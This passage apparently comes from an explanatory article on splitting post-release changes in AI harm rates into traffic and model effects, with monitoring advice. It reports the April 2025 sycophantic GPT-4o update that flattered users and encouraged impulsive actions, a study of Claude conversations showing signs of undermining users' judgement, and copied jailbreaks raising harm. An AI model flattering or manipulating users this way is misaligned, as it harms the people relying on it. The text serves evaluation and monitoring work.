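| Old model, new traffic | 3.00 | 0.97 | 3.97 |
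| New model, new traffic | 1.50 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

The rate rises from 1.99 to 2.47 although the model has improved, because the change in traffic adds 1.98 and the change in the model removes only 1.50.

The split depends on the order of the steps. If we change the model first, the rate falls by only 0.50, from 1.99 to 1.49, and the change in traffic then adds 0.98. The new model prevents more harm on the new traffic because that traffic contains three times as many sensitive prompts. Kitagawa's two-part formula averages the two orders, which gives +1.48 for traffic and −1.00 for the model. The figure of −1.50 is specifically the effect of the new model on current traffic.

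The order also matters in real data. In the image experiment, if we replay the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on the better model, the model accounts for 51% of the gain. But the DALL-E 3 users' prompts improved DALL-E 2's images by only 0.0020, which wasn't statistically significant, so if we change the prompts first, the model accounts for about 88% of the gain.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the traffic changed. If people would have asked more sensitive questions anyway, keeping the old model would have led to a harm rate of 3.97 per 100,000. If they asked more because the new model was better at answering them, the rate would have stayed at 1.99 with the old model. In that case, the release raised the rate by 0.48 per 100,000, even though the new model is at least as safe on every kind of prompt.

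The "model" part can also include changes that the model didn't cause. In the example where users copy successful jailbreaks, the share of jailbreak-like prompts stays at 0.10%, but those prompts become more likely to produce harmful output. The split would count the whole increase of 36.6 per 100,000 as a model change, although the model is the same. Running one model on both sets of prompts avoids this mistake. If the stratum's harm rates differ with the same model, system and judge, the prompts inside it have changed.

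Some kinds of prompt may appear in only one period, so the analyst can't compare their harm probabilities across periods. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares outcomes on an intermediate distribution of inputs. It treats both the shift from the old inputs to this distribution and the shift from this distribution to the new inputs as changes in inputs. If the intermediate distribution includes only kinds of prompt found in both periods, the effect of a new kind of prompt counts as part of the traffic change.

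*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might undermine users' own judgement. These signs became more common over time, especially around June 2025. The six topics with the highest rates all grew as a share of conversations, and the rates within them also rose. The rise within topics could come from the model, but the paper also suggests that users may have become more comfortable being vulnerable or asking for advice. The conversations came from user feedback, which over-represents problems, so the absolute rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

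### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Offline tests had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version for comparison, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

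The mismatch was mainly in what OpenAI measured. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B test used real people and their own prompts, but it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns. Since people may enjoy flattery, a larger test with the same measures could have been just as misleading. A replay would also have missed the problem unless its judge or audit had checked for sycophancy.

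Changes in traffic made the omission more serious. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions change over time. But the sudden change in behaviour came from the model. OpenAI thinks several changes in training combined to cause it, including a new reward based on users' ratings, and traffic is unlikely to have changed enough in three days to explain it.

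### What to monitor and when to re-estimate

After a release, a developer can monitor the prompts, the model and the judge separately:

- Each stratum's share of traffic, with new users counted separately, and any sudden growth in near-identical prompts.
- The harm rate in each stratum, from random samples of live conversations.
- The live product's replies to a fixed set of prompts, which can reveal a change in the system.
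- The judge's labels on a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled.
- Complaints and a random sample of conversations, read for problems that no existing category covers.

Traffic shares are much easier to track than harm rates. In the example with sensitive prompts, a weekly sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about 100 sensitive ones, so a rise in their share from 1% to 2% would be obvious. The same sample would contain only 0.2 harmful replies on average. The developer can therefore update the shares every week and recompute Σ pᵢ′hᵢ with the existing harm probabilities, without judging any new replies.

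It is reasonable to re-estimate when this figure changes by more than the forecast's usual error. With an error of 1.5×, the developer in the example would re-estimate when sensitive prompts reached about 2% of traffic, which would raise the rate from 1.99 to 2.98. The calculation can't detect stronger jailbreaks within a stratum, so if a jailbreak prompt is widely copied, the developer needs a new estimate of that stratum's harm probability even if the stratum's share of traffic hasn't changed. The developer also needs a new estimate after introducing a new model, tool, filter or set of system instructions, or after opening the product to a new group of users.

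One measurement soon after release isn't enough, because people may take longer to learn what the model will do. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's production rates from 7 to 21 days after its release, so their results don't show how well the forecasts held up in later months.
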